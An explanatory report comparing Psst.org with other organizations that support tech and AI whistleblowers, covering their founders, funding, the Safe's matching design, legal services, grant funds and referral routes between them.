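# Psst.org and the other organizations that support tech and AI whistleblowers

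## The organizations and the people who connect them

Psst.org (Psst) is a nonprofit that gives free legal advice to people in technology and AI who have seen something at work that worries them. It also runs the Safe, an encrypted online deposit box that lets its lawyers connect colleagues who have reported similar concerns. Three veterans of whistleblower support and nonprofit work founded Psst in September 2024. The field already included the Government Accountability Project, Whistleblower Aid, The Signals Network and a Berlin project now named the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) also started in 2024. People have moved between some of these groups, especially from The Signals Network to Psst.

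A whistleblower support organization advises people who are thinking of speaking up and helps them afterward. The Government Accountability Project describes its work as legal advice, advocacy with members of Congress and the media, and mediation. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who knows something about a company that the public does not. Insiders become whistleblowers when they disclose suspected wrongdoing or danger to an employer, an authority or the public. Many never do, and Psst wants to reach them too. Psst's *About US* promises help "without having to go full 'whistleblower'".

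Many potential whistleblowers hold back because they fear retaliation, which is punishment by an employer for raising a concern. Whistleblowers of America's *Contact Information* gives examples ranging from dismissal and demotion to ridicule and blacklisting. Employers can also retaliate by suing. Attorney-client privilege offers some protection because, with some exceptions, nobody can demand in court a client's confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice. TIME, reporting on Psst's launch, pointed out that privilege protects only against opponents who respect legal norms.

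### The groups

The Government Accountability Project, founded in 1977, is the oldest of these organizations. It is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. UNCAC Coalition's *Government Accountability Project*, a profile on an anti-corruption network's site, places it in Washington, DC. It addresses misconduct in government and business. According to its own *International Leader in Whistleblower Protection*, it has worked with more than 8,000 whistleblowers.

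Whistleblower Aid is also a Washington nonprofit. The lawyer John Tye co-founded it in 2017. Its clients have come from government and technology companies, and the best known is Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021.

Journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers founded The Signals Network, also in 2017. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *The Signals Network (International)*, it is a US 501(c)(3) that supports people anywhere in the world who have shared public-interest information with the press, with a focus on Big Tech. A wiki entry, *The Signals Network*, lists its headquarters as San Francisco.

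AIWI began in early 2024 as OAISIS and took its current name in summer 2025. It serves people who work at the frontier of AI, and its leaders, Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, are former tech entrepreneurs. AIWI is legally housed within Whistleblower-Netzwerk e.V., a German registered association that has advised whistleblowers since 2006. LASST, a US nonprofit, maintains a legal defense fund for AI safety whistleblowers, the narrowest clientele of the six organizations.

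Psst opened the Safe to government employees as well as tech workers on January 20, 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Its announcements carry a Baltimore dateline, but it has no central office, and its staff work remotely from Europe and the United States. It had five staff members in August 2025, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025).

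### From The Signals Network to Psst

Jennifer Gibson, a US lawyer living in Britain, spent ten years at the human-rights group Reprieve, working mostly on American drone strikes. She then ran the Whistleblower Protection Program at The Signals Network, where she helped support Daniel Motaung, a Meta whistleblower, and Mark MacGann, the former Uber executive behind the Uber Files, a leak of more than 100,000 company records. Rebecca Petras, a former journalist, headed operations at The Signals Network. The Online News Association's 2024 conference site still listed her in that job, so she must have moved to Psst close to its founding. Kristin Brown was the staff attorney for Gibson's program and took the same title at Psst.

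MacGann, whom The Signals Network had supported, joined Psst's founding board. He thus helped oversee an organization co-founded by the lawyer who had worked with him while at The Signals Network. These ties show where Psst got its experience, but they do not make it a branch or a project of The Signals Network.

Amber Scorah, the third founder, came from outside that circle. She grew up as a Jehovah's Witness in Vancouver, left the community, and spoke out against its restrictions. She later co-founded Lioness, which helped people tell their stories of misconduct at work and became an outlet for first-person essays.

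Lioness and The Signals Network both worked on the Tech Worker Handbook, a free online guide for tech workers deciding whether to go public, three years before Psst existed. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had left Pinterest after speaking out about racial and gender discrimination there, launched the handbook in October 2021. The handbook's *Contributors* credits The Signals Network under the legal guide and Lioness under the media guide. The Whistleblowing International Network (WIN), an association of support groups, helped tech workers tell their own stories. *Being a tech whistleblower is dangerous and expensive* (Werdmuller, 2021) quotes a news report from the launch that names all three groups.

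The Handbook also connects individuals. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments* for the legal guide include Mary Inman, a whistleblower lawyer who now chairs Psst's board, and Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project. The Signals Network's *Board, Advisors and Friends* lists Ozoma among the organization's "friends." This is documented joint work between the groups that Psst's founders came from, but the credits don't name Gibson, Petras or Scorah, so they don't show whether the founders first met through it.

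Ozoma wrote in the Tech Worker Handbook that speaking out "should not be a solo or poorly resourced endeavor". The Handbook addressed the lack of resources with guidance on finding a lawyer, handling the press and securing a phone, but it gave worried workers no way to find colleagues who shared their concerns.

### Why the founders wanted a new organization

Gibson's main example comes from Meta during the war in Gaza. She told the Columbia Journalism Review (*Whisper Networking*, 2025) that three insiders had information about how the company was moderating posts, "each with a piece of the puzzle". Two were working with different journalists and the third with a civil society group. No one put the pieces together, and the story never came out. Gibson concluded that acting collectively "requires a centralization of information", meaning one place where all the pieces can be seen together.

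Petras made a related argument. She told CJR that the traditional model "could not solve the supply issue" because the few people willing to take the full risk will never provide enough information to hold large companies to account. On this view, better care for each whistleblower is worthwhile but doesn't fix the shortage. More people have to come forward, and they will do so only if it is less risky.

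Part of the difficulty is what Gibson calls the first-mover problem, in which several colleagues may share a worry but never learn of each other because nobody wants to speak first. *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), reports that MacGann, for example, held back his evidence for many months while he waited for other concerned colleagues to step forward. Gibson also told GIJN that companies had reacted to Haugen's disclosures by watching employees more closely and locking down information, so that each insider now tends to hold a smaller piece of it.

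The Meta case is limited evidence against the older groups because it rests on Gibson's account alone. She has not identified the three insiders, which confidentiality would explain, but without more detail no one can judge whether pooling their information would have produced a publishable story. The Signals Network's stated program is also not limited to people who have already gone public. It includes teaching workers about their rights and the available support before they decide anything. The founders have better support for their narrower point that the program as described has no way to introduce undecided insiders to one another.

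In its first year, the people who approached Psst also wanted more conventional help than the theory would suggest. Most of them wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, Gibson told GIJN.

The Signals Network is not known to have replied publicly to the founders' criticism. When Psst (2026) announced on February 27 that Gibson would become its executive director, it cited her time as legal director of The Signals Network and her work there with MacGann as credentials.

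Gibson's two co-founders, Scorah and Petras, have since started Back Channel, a coalition "now forming", according to Back Channel's *The founders*. Tech Policy Press' *Amber Scorah* describes it as an alliance for AI accountability and lists Psst among Scorah's previous ventures. Of the three, only Gibson's current position at Psst is certain. By mid-2026 Psst's staff page had no entry for Petras but still listed Scorah as a director, and neither organization has publicly explained whether she holds both roles.

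### Who hosts AIWI

One directory, the Civic Tech Field Guide, lists Psst.org as AIWI's parent organization in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)*, last modified in March 2026. Its *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* (2026) also attributes one of AIWI's web guides to Psst, with an address at Harvard's Berkman center.

The directory is almost certainly wrong. AIWI calls itself an independent nonprofit project "currently hosted by Whistleblower Netzwerk e.V." Its team page includes the association's managing director, Kosmas Zittel, and its *Support Us* page directs European donors to the association's bank account. The association's annual report, *Jahrestätigkeitsbericht 2025*, also lists AIWI among its own projects and refers to Psst as a "partner" on a joint publication. Psst does work with a lab at the Berkman center on the Safe. Confusing a partner with a parent organization would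 explain both the listing and the address, but this is a guess.

The strongest evidence comes from the official register that German law requires groups to join if they lobby parliament. The association's entry, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), records a large grant to it for "the project" AIWI. The entry dates from July 1, 2026, and is the latest evidence on the question, so the host may have changed since then. AIWI itself uses the word "currently" to describe the arrangement, and its team page mentions a volunteer who helps with "legal entity elements", which may point to plans for a separate body.

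### Membership of WIN

Psst, The Signals Network and AIWI's host all belong to the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN), though on different terms. WIN's *Membership* distinguishes members from associates. Members are national nonprofits that give whistleblowers free legal advice, and they elect a majority of WIN's trustees from their own ranks. Associates are a broader class that also includes international groups and groups that do advocacy, research or investigation, and they take part in most of WIN's activities.

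Whistleblower-Netzwerk is a full member of the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN). The Signals Network and Psst are associates, and Psst joined on May 2, 2025, according to *WIN Welcomes New Associate* (2025). AIWI is connected to WIN through its host and has no separate membership on record. The status of the Government Accountability Project, Whistleblower Aid and LASST in WIN is unconfirmed. Shared membership gives these groups a place to meet, but it is not evidence that any two of them have handled a case together.

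### Funders

Psst has disclosed little about its funding. CJR reported that Psst received seed money from the "Silicon Valley Community Fund", a regional charity, and from individuals whom the founders would not name. Six months later, Petras told Jones that the money came from a private tech foundation and individual donors. She did not name the foundation, which may or may not be the charity CJR mentioned.

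AIWI's main funder, National Philanthropic Trust UK, is publicly known because of the German register. In 2025 it gave Whistleblower-Netzwerk, AIWI's German host, between €220,001 and €230,000 earmarked for AIWI. That was more than three-fifths of the donations the association received that year, and more than its total income in 2024, which was €168,500 according to its *Rechenschaftsbericht und Jahresabschluss 2024*. AIWI added two paid staff in 2025.

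No known funder supports both Psst and AIWI, but the disclosures could easily miss one. National Philanthropic Trust UK gives money on behalf of other donors, so the register does not show whose money reached AIWI. The same is true of Psst's seed money if, as seems likely, CJR meant the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also passes on gifts from donors who hold funds with it. It is also unknown whether Psst shares a donor with The Signals Network, the Government Accountability Project, Whistleblower Aid or LASST.

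The closest thing to a shared funder is Omidyar Network, an investment and grant-making group. Three years before Psst began, it paid for the Tech Worker Handbook, which The Signals Network, Lioness and WIN all worked on. The Handbook's credits do not list how much of the money, if any, went to each of them.

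## How the organizations differ in what they offer an insider

Psst, The Signals Network, Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project all offer legal advice, help with journalists and some way to get counseling. Only Psst also offers, through the Safe, to store a concern and watch for a colleague who shares it, which it calls matching.

### How the Safe works today

Psst begins with warnings. Visitors on a work device or network should leave, clear the browser's cache and come back on a personal device, because their employer may already have logged the visit. The insider then writes a detailed description of the concern and can tag it with the organization, the department and the type of problem. Psst does not want documents or classified information at this stage. After that there are three options:

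- send the deposit to Psst's lawyers right away;
- keep it encrypted unless it matches someone else's;
- save it privately with a date stamp, for possible use later.

In its coverage of Psst's first year, GIJN reported that private saving did not work yet, but the Safe's login page has offered it since at least December 2025.

Anyone who picks either of the first two options confirms that they are seeking legal advice. This confirmation matters because attorney-client privilege protects requests for legal advice, and storage alone may not qualify. Psst describes whatever workers save as "protected under legal privilege", but that claim looks weaker for people who save privately, because they have not asked a lawyer for anything.

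For people who choose to wait, Psst's lawyers search for matches by hand. They compare tags, and if two deposits seem to overlap, a lawyer decrypts them to check. The lawyer then contacts each depositor separately to discuss the options. Neither learns the other's identity or what the other wrote without that person's agreement. TIME reported that if both consent, Psst can bring them together to discuss the issue and perhaps start a lawsuit. They can also go to the press, anonymously if they like, or do nothing.

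In the Tech Worker Handbook's *Glossary*, Mary Inman, a founding member of Psst's board, warns that a meeting with a lawyer loses privilege if anyone present is not the lawyer's client in the same matter. Matched insiders would therefore normally need to become clients in one matter before they compare notes in front of a lawyer.

According to Psst's home page, depositors can choose to have their information decrypted after a match. But according to its login page, the lawyer decrypts the information first, and depositing counts as consent. The login page is more specific and is probably right, so anyone who chooses to wait should assume that a Psst lawyer may read the deposit before getting in touch.

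### The Harvard design

In 2025 engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab designed a version that would not need a lawyer for that step. Nora Trapp, a senior engineer there, describes two sets of prototypes, one to verify that depositors work where they say they do and one to match their reports.

There are three ways to verify a depositor. The first detects that the person is connecting from the employer's network, while disguising the visit as traffic to an ordinary website. The second proves that a site such as LinkedIn has confirmed the person's work email address, without revealing the person's name. In the third, the insider emails a computer-generated grocery list from a work account to a personal one, and the signature that the company's mail server automatically adds proves where the message came from.

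Matching relies on what the lab calls the Rendezvous Protocol:

1. The insider's own device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst, can decrypt it.
2. The device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organizations. No single fragment is readable.
3. Each server counts the reports that carry the same tags. According to the Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, a match means the same company and the same type of issue.
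4. Once the count reaches a threshold, which the recipient sets at two or more, the servers release their fragments. If enough servers agree, the recipient can reassemble the reports and decrypt them.

Under the Harvard design, even Psst couldn't read a report until then. In the live Safe it can, because its lawyers have the key. TIME pointed out that an adversary could sue Psst to get it. Such legal demands don't always succeed. The Government Accountability Project has defeated two subpoenas in federal court that would have forced it to reveal names. But the Harvard design would give better protection, since Psst couldn't hand over a report's contents if it couldn't read them.

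Psst does not appear to be running this design yet. In early December 2026, Psst's *Safe* still listed encrypted pattern recognition among the features of "upcoming versions". In mid-2026 Psst was advertising a contract of about three months for an engineer to build the next version from the prototypes. It sought experience with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect, but the advertisement does not mention the Rendezvous Protocol. The next Safe may therefore rely mainly on hardware, which Trapp acknowledges means trusting manufacturers, some of which have a history of security flaws.

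Automation could also miss related deposits. A lawyer who looks through the tags can notice that "fraud" and "misleading investors" might be the same story, but software that requires identical tags would not. Verification keeps out strangers, but it wouldn't stop a loyal employee from making a decoy deposit at the company's request. The main protections against such deposits are still the lawyers' judgment and each depositor's right to refuse contact.

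### Does matching help?

Matching is meant to ease the fear of going first and to combine partial evidence. Gibson also argues that a company can't easily punish one person when it doesn't know which member of a group supplied the information. Her example is a group of former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was pitching AI to oil companies while promoting the technology's climate benefits. That case supports acting together, but it doesn't show whether the Safe works, because Psst was already representing the group when the Safe opened.

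The only known published figures on Psst's use come from Gibson's interview with GIJN. In its first year, Psst received roughly 100 requests for support, including deposits from 55 people in a test version of the Safe. The matching system had found at least one pair of colleagues with similar concerns, but Gibson could not give details, so the outcome is unknown. She hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year and for more use of matching.

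One match is not surprising at that size. Suppose, for illustration, that depositors were spread evenly over 1,000 combinations of employer and concern. Fifty-five people make 1,485 possible pairs, of which one or two would match. Two hundred people make 19,900 pairs, of which about 20 would match. Matches rise roughly with the square of the number of depositors, so a small Safe can look like a failure when a somewhat larger one might not. Real deposits probably cluster at a few big companies, which would produce more matches, but most people have asked for a lawyer at once, which leaves fewer waiting for a match.

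GIJN reported that the founders loosely modeled the Safe on Callisto Vault, which links students who accuse the same person of sexually assaulting them. Matching people by a name is much more precise than matching them by a worry about how a company tests its products.

Waiting can also hurt the insider. The Government Accountability Project warns that some legal claims expire in as little as 30 days, others in three years. An insider who has suffered no retaliation may have no such claim yet, but one who loses a job while waiting for a match could miss the deadline. Waiting could also mean losing a reward under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government. The reward goes to the first person or group to file, and the *Glossary* notes that a later, identical claim may earn nothing. Two matched colleagues could file jointly. But a date-stamped deposit is not a court filing,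 so a depositor who is still waiting could lose out to a colleague who never used the Safe.

Psst's advice on timing is somewhat at odds with the waiting option. AIWI's *Psst*, a profile in AIWI's online directory, tells insiders to make contact "as early as possible" because that makes it easier to limit the risk. Psst is not known to have replied publicly to the point about deadlines, though anyone worried about one can ask for a lawyer immediately. Gibson told TIME that she accepts the model's limits but considers the status quo riskier. She told GIJN that Psst needs to make more people aware of matching.

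For now, the waiting option makes sense only for someone who has a fragment of a story, has not suffered retaliation and would otherwise stay silent. Anyone with a possible legal claim should talk to a lawyer first.

### The services side by side

Most people who come to Psst want a lawyer, so its conventional services matter more in practice than matching does, and other organizations offer similar services. The table below starts from AIWI's undated directory profiles. Those of Psst and The Signals Network were online in August 2025, and those of Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project were online in June 2026. Where a group's own site differs from its profile, the table gives both versions.

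| | Psst | The Signals Network | Whistleblower Aid | Government Accountability Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous intake | Yes, including legal advice | Yes | First contact only; proof of identity before any advice | No; the form asks for a name |
| Fees | None | None | None, except a small share of any SEC reward | About $85–$175 an hour; free first consultation; free for clients with no job or resources |
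| Where its lawyers are admitted | California, New York, Washington, DC | New York | Washington, DC, Maryland, New York, Connecticut | Washington, DC, Maryland, Florida |
| Must the insider suspect lawbreaking? | No | No | Unclear | AIWI: the case needs a legal dimension. Own site: serious dangers also count |
| Financial aid | Small defense fund | Grants from its protection fund | AIWI: none. Older version of its site: rent support for some clients | Through partners |
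| Media work | In-house | In-house and through partners | In-house | AIWI: through partners. Own site: does its own media advocacy |
| Psychological support | Referrals and peer support | Counseling through partners | In-house | Through partners |
| Cases it declines | Outside tech and government; classified information; individual labor disputes | National security; illegally gathered information; individual labor disputes | No public interest | Small-scale issues; pure discrimination claims; most disputes over benefits; scam victims |

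The groups' own sites mostly support AIWI's profiles. Psst's *How we can help* and The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* describe broadly the same free services as the profiles. The hourly rates come from the Government Accountability Project's *Online Intake Application*. Whistleblower Aid's *Our Services*, which dates from around the 2020 election, said the group hoped to help some clients with rent or a mortgage, but AIWI's later entry is probably a better guide to the financial help it offers.

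The groups differ most clearly on anonymity. Psst will advise people without knowing their names. Whistleblower Aid says on *SecureDrop*, the page for its encrypted contact system, that it is "impossible" to give legal advice without first verifying the person's identity, though communications before verification are still privileged. The Government Accountability Project asks for a name, an address and a full employment history at the start. Response times also differ. Psst aims to answer within three business days, Whistleblower Aid generally tells people within two weeks if it is turning them down, and the Government Accountability Project's review can take a month.

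Of the four, only Psst lists a lawyer admitted in California, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters. A California license is less important in federal matters, which make up much of whistleblower law, and all four groups can bring in outside counsel. None of them lists a lawyer admitted outside the United States. This is a limitation for Psst in particular, because AIWI's profile of Psst gives its jurisdictions as the US and the UK. Gibson lives in Britain but is listed as licensed in California.

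The older groups have more experience. AIWI reports that The Signals Network supported about 40 people in a year, a third of them in tech, and finds free legal representation for 70% of its clients. About half of Whistleblower Aid's cases are in tech. The Government Accountability Project has by far the longest record, though AIWI describes the group's background in tech and AI as limited.

### Whether a law must have been broken

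The row on lawbreaking matters more in AI than in most industries. Someone who reports toxic waste or false accounts can usually point to a law, but an engineer who believes a company is about to release a dangerous model after rushed tests may not be able to. In its AIWI profile, Psst says it accepts concerns about conduct that is legal but risky, unethical or "just plain wrong", and that almost everything in AI falls into this category. The Microsoft disclosure is an example, since selling AI to oil companies is legal. The Signals Network is similarly open, defining a whistleblower as someone who discloses, or is thinking of disclosing, a threat or harm to the public interest through their work.

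It is unclear whether Whistleblower Aid takes cases that involve no lawbreaking, because its AIWI profile contradicts itself. The profile lists cases with "no clear law-breaking but with significant public interest" among those it takes, but the next line puts cases with no suspected lawbreaking out of scope. Together, the lines may mean that an insider must suspect a violation but need not be sure of it. On its contact page, Whistleblower Aid asks for a claim of "waste, fraud, abuse or illegality". That is wider than lawbreaking but does not obviously cover a lawful product that might be dangerous, so an AI worker with that kind of concern would have to ask whether the organization would take the case.

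According to AIWI's profile, the Government Accountability Project doesn't take cases with no legal dimension. The organization's own definition is broader and includes a "substantial and specific danger to public health, safety, or the environment", and its intake form has boxes for such dangers. But that language follows the statute that protects federal employees, and staff at private companies can't rely on that statute. Dana Gold, the group's director of advocacy, said in 2024, when discussing OpenAI, that "there is no one law that protects corporate or private employees" who report serious abuses. States have since begun to pass protections specific to AI, but federal ones were still only proposed as of November 2025, according to AIWI.

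An insider worried about a lawful danger therefore needs to know both whether an organization will take the case and whether any law forbids the employer to retaliate. Psst is open to such cases, but that doesn't mean the law protects the insider from retaliation.

### Haugen, Zatko and Baig

Whistleblower Aid's two best-known tech cases show the conventional model at its most effective. In both, lawyers worked with a single named person who had a great deal of evidence. The organization helped Frances Haugen release internal Facebook documents, arranged congressional hearings and coordinated coverage with The Wall Street Journal and *60 Minutes*. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, came to it alleging serious security and privacy failures. With a private firm as co-counsel, it sent his disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Justice Department, the Federal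 Trade Commission and committees of Congress.

The case of Attaullah Baig, Psst's most prominent AI-era client from Big Tech, looks much the same. Baig was head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, he alleged that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that account takeovers affected 100,000 users a day. He sued Meta in September 2025 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of public companies who report certain kinds of fraud.

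Psst advised Baig on his disclosures and found him an employment lawyer who would take the case at no cost to him. Bloomberg Government called Gibson an attorney for him, but Baig's *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2025) lists only lawyers from a private California firm, Schonbrun Seplow Harris Hoffman & Zeldes. So Psst helped represent Baig while the firm handled the litigation. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that matching played any part. Whistleblower Aid could plausibly have taken the same case, since it closely resembles Zatko's.

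The court's response also shows how much depends on the statute. On March 23, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit but left Baig free to amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she held that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC disclosure rules, or the elements of securities or wire fraud. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* gives another ground, that his cybersecurity reports did not relate to internal accounting controls. The judge did not need to decide whether WhatsApp was insecure, because Baig's reports could have been accurate and still fallen outside the statute.

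Baig then filed a fourth version of his complaint. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that by late October 2026 Meta was asking the judge to dismiss it permanently. Meta argues that the complaint repeats theories the court has already rejected and doesn't show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his reports. No ruling on that request is known.

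## How cases, expertise and money pass between them

AIWI offers the clearest public route to a lawyer for an insider with a concern. The insider first asks outside experts a question without revealing any secrets. If the answers are worrying, AIWI can introduce the insider to a group, such as Psst, whose lawyers can hear the facts. No public record shows anyone going from AIWI to Psst, though both would keep such a case confidential.

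### From a question to a lawyer

The route starts with Third Opinion, AIWI's service for people at the frontier of AI who can't tell whether something they have seen is cause for concern. AIWI's *Third Opinion* sets out the process:

1. The insider writes a question that contains no confidential information and gives no clue to the writer or the employer. AIWI's test is whether a knowledgeable colleague who saw the question could guess where it came from.
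2. The insider submits it through a form that opens only over Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. AIWI stores no email address, so the insider has to keep logging in to look for a reply.
3. On an anonymous call, AIWI and the insider sharpen the question and agree on which experts should see it. AIWI asks what type of organization the insider works for, so that it can choose independent experts.
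4. Experts who accept AIWI's confidentiality terms receive the question. Their answers can take several weeks. AIWI relays the answers and any follow-up questions.
5. The insider either stops there or asks for an introduction to a support organization.

AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity, or earlier on request. Until then, AIWI says, a court could conceivably force it to hand the conversation over. Privilege doesn't apply at this stage, so the insider's protection is to leave secrets out of the conversation.

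Experts who see only a general question can explain what would be worrying, but they can't judge whether it has happened. AIWI doesn't promise to find an expert for every question or guarantee that the answers are right. The experts may use a question to inform their own research, as long as they don't reveal where it came from.

AIWI introduces people to support organizations through its Contact Hub, a directory of seven that includes Psst. AIWI will help people choose among them, but the *Contact Hub* warns that this conversation "is not legally privileged" and could come out in later legal proceedings. It therefore asks people not to describe their concern at all. They can discuss what kinds of help exist and which groups usually handle situations like theirs, and share the facts only with the lawyers.

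According to AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, AIWI also introduces the Third Opinion experts to the insider's new lawyers where the law allows. The lawyers can then combine their experience of whistleblowing with the experts' knowledge of AI. An insider who wants the same experts again should probably say so before the 21 days run out, because after that AIWI may no longer have the record that links them to the question.

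### What AIWI and Psst can do for each other

AIWI can refer people who need a lawyer to Psst, and Psst can turn to AIWI for technical knowledge. AIWI's profile of Psst describes it as "aligned to integrate expertise" from Third Opinion's experts on AI cases, which presumably means Psst is willing to involve them. Third Opinion also takes questions from attorneys, so Psst's lawyers could consult it without a client referral from AIWI.

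The tie is not exclusive, since AIWI's profiles of The Signals Network, Whistleblower Aid and Whistleblower-Netzwerk, which hosts AIWI, contain nearly the same sentence. The repetition suggests that each group accepted a standard line rather than making a separate agreement with AIWI. AIWI's profile of the Government Accountability Project does not include the sentence, although AIWI tells insiders in general terms that they can ask established support groups to bring in AIWI's experts.

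There is no documented case of Psst using a Third Opinion expert, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the experts agree not to reveal that a question reached them through the service and Psst's lawyers are also bound by confidentiality. The public evidence shows only a stated willingness to cooperate. The people involved know each other, and AIWI's website thanks Jennifer Gibson of Psst and Delphine Halgand-Mishra, executive director of The Signals Network, among those who support its work.

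### Where Psst sends people it can't help

According to AIWI's profile of Psst, Psst will help refer people whose cases fall outside its focus, such as individual labor disputes, to specialized attorneys. Psst's entry in AIWI's guide to grants says that it tries to pass on anyone it can't assist, perhaps to "employment counsel in your jurisdiction" or to a better-equipped support organization, but doesn't name one. Psst's own account of its services doesn't mention any other whistleblower group.

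Psst finds outside lawyers for whistleblowers, as it did for Attaullah Baig. But Baig was a client Psst continued to advise, so his case is little evidence of what happens to people Psst turns away.

The older groups describe their links to each other in equally general terms. The Government Accountability Project offers referrals "when possible" to whistleblower attorneys or other organizations. Its *Referral Network & Co-Counsel Partnerships* describes a list of private attorneys whose experience with whistleblowers the group has confirmed. The group takes no fee for suggesting them, and it also works alongside private firms on long or expensive cases. Whistleblower Aid promises to try to connect people it can't help to "lawyers or others who can help", according to what appears to be a copy of its website.

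No known public source shows Psst referring people to Whistleblower Aid or the Government Accountability Project, or either of them referring people to Psst. The Government Accountability Project does send people whose claims are only about discrimination to a directory run by the National Employment Lawyers Association. Tech Worker Handbook, a guide that The Signals Network worked on, lists the Government Accountability Project in *Partners*, which gives the guide a published connection to that organization that Psst lacks.

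The Whistleblowing International Network (WIN) is one indirect channel for referrals. The Government Accountability Project says it co-founded WIN and often uses it to connect whistleblowers with nongovernmental organizations. Psst is a WIN associate, so the two organizations could refer cases through the network, but no such referral is on record.

The groups' specialties suggest where referrals would make sense, though the examples here are not known arrangements. An engineer with concerns about a classified military AI system would be a poor fit for Psst and a better one for Whistleblower Aid, which handles national security cases. The engineer could also be referred to WHISPeR, a legal program whose clients have included Edward Snowden. It doesn't accept classified information either, according to AIWI's *Whisper*, but it will represent people suspected of disclosing it.

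A referral can also cost insiders their anonymity, since Whistleblower Aid, unlike Psst, won't advise people until it has verified who they are.

### Three funds for legal and personal costs

AIWI describes cooperation most concretely where money is involved. Its guide to defense grants, last updated in November 2025, covers three organizations that both give legal advice and make grants: LASST, Psst and The Signals Network. All three offer a privileged first consultation, which can be anonymous, and can pay for expenses a whistleblower has not yet incurred.

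Their funds cover different things. The table combines the comparison in AIWI's guide with the guide's more detailed entries on *LASST*, *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* and Psst.

| | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | US legal issues and expenses only | Global; the Contact Hub lists only the US and UK | Global |
| Who can apply | AI insiders, and supporters such as relatives and journalists | Current and former tech insiders | Individuals in tech, AI, health care, finance, the public sector and other fields |
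| Outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Court costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living costs | No | Yes, during proceedings | Yes, but not long-term |
| Security and mental health | No | Yes | Yes |
| Media and career support | No | Yes in the comparison; absent from the detailed entry | Yes |
| Timing of payment | Prefers to pay after the expense | Can pay in advance | Prefers to pay in advance |
| Proof of financial need | Not for whistleblowers | Case by case | Considers assets and other funding |

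LASST's fund covers the narrowest range of expenses, but it covers legal work thoroughly, including technical consultants when a case needs them. The Signals Network covers the widest range and says an application takes one or two days, though the formal application requires a lawyer. Psst's entry lists no type of expense it cannot cover, but AIWI's profile of Psst calls the fund "small", and the guide marks Psst's support for outside lawyers as limited.

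The two pages differ on where Psst can help, which matters to anyone outside the US and UK. They may differ because Psst can send money anywhere but can give legal advice in fewer places. Neither page gives this explanation, so it makes sense for applicants to ask.

The guide gives no grant sizes, so it is hard to tell how much the money would cover. It says that legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, citing a page titled "Financial, Health and Other Costs of Whistleblowing Cited, Even When Settling", but doesn't say which countries or how many cases the figures come from. Even so, one case near the top of the range could seriously deplete a small fund.

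Some whistleblowers won't need a grant to pay their lawyer, because lawyers often take strong cases under the False Claims Act or before the SEC in return for a share of any reward. The guide says attorneys receive 15–30% of what the government recovers, but under the False Claims Act that is the whistleblower's portion, and the lawyer receives a percentage of it.

The guide recommends that insiders approach one organization first, mainly because every extra conversation spreads knowledge of the case. If that organization is a poor fit, it should say so and, with the insider's consent, refer them to another. If it can pay only part of the cost, it may be able to arrange funding for the rest. In the guide's example, LASST pays the legal expenses while another fund pays for living costs or mental health support, which is easier to coordinate through one point of contact.

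There are two exceptions. People in a hurry may approach several groups at once, as long as they tell each group they are doing so. People who already have a lawyer should let the lawyer make contact, which helps protect privilege. The guide says the funds "might" make joint grants, and no completed joint grant is publicly known.

### An engineer in Europe

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in Munich discovers that managers are withholding failed safety tests from customers and regulators. The steps below follow the groups' published rules.

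At first the engineer doesn't know whether this is unusual. Using a personal computer, the engineer asks experts through Third Opinion when a developer should disclose that a model has failed a safety test, and what leading labs have done in public. That general question is safe to ask, but it isn't safe to write "My company hid three failed tests last month", because nothing said to AIWI or the experts is privileged. AIWI gives a similar example, in which a worker's blunt question about whether a lab should publish its test results is reworded to ask about criteria and precedents.

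AIWI also suggests that whistleblowers disguise their writing style with a language model that runs on their own computer, which is less risky than using a commercial chatbot. The Signals Network warns that using AI to write requests for support is not secure and may jeopardize legal privilege.

**Choosing an organization.** Three weeks later, two experts reply that hiding such results from a regulator would be serious. The engineer then asks AIWI which organizations help people in Germany. The engineer may mention needing a lawyer but still says nothing about the tests. This conversation isn't privileged either.

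The engineer picks Psst, opens the Safe and immediately asks for a lawyer. The engineer can then describe the tests, who withheld them and who received incomplete results, without giving a name. Psst asks for a secure way to reply, such as a Signal number. Because the engineer has asked for legal advice, Psst treats the information as privileged.

A German court might take a different view of whether the conversation is protected. Psst's lawyers hold only US licenses, and The Signals Network's profile mentions legal privilege only for "US-centered cases". The engineer should therefore first ask which country's rules protect the conversation, and whether a German lawyer should join before it goes further. Psst says it may be able to refer people to local employment counsel. Another option is Whistleblower-Netzwerk, which gives free advice and knows German and EU law.

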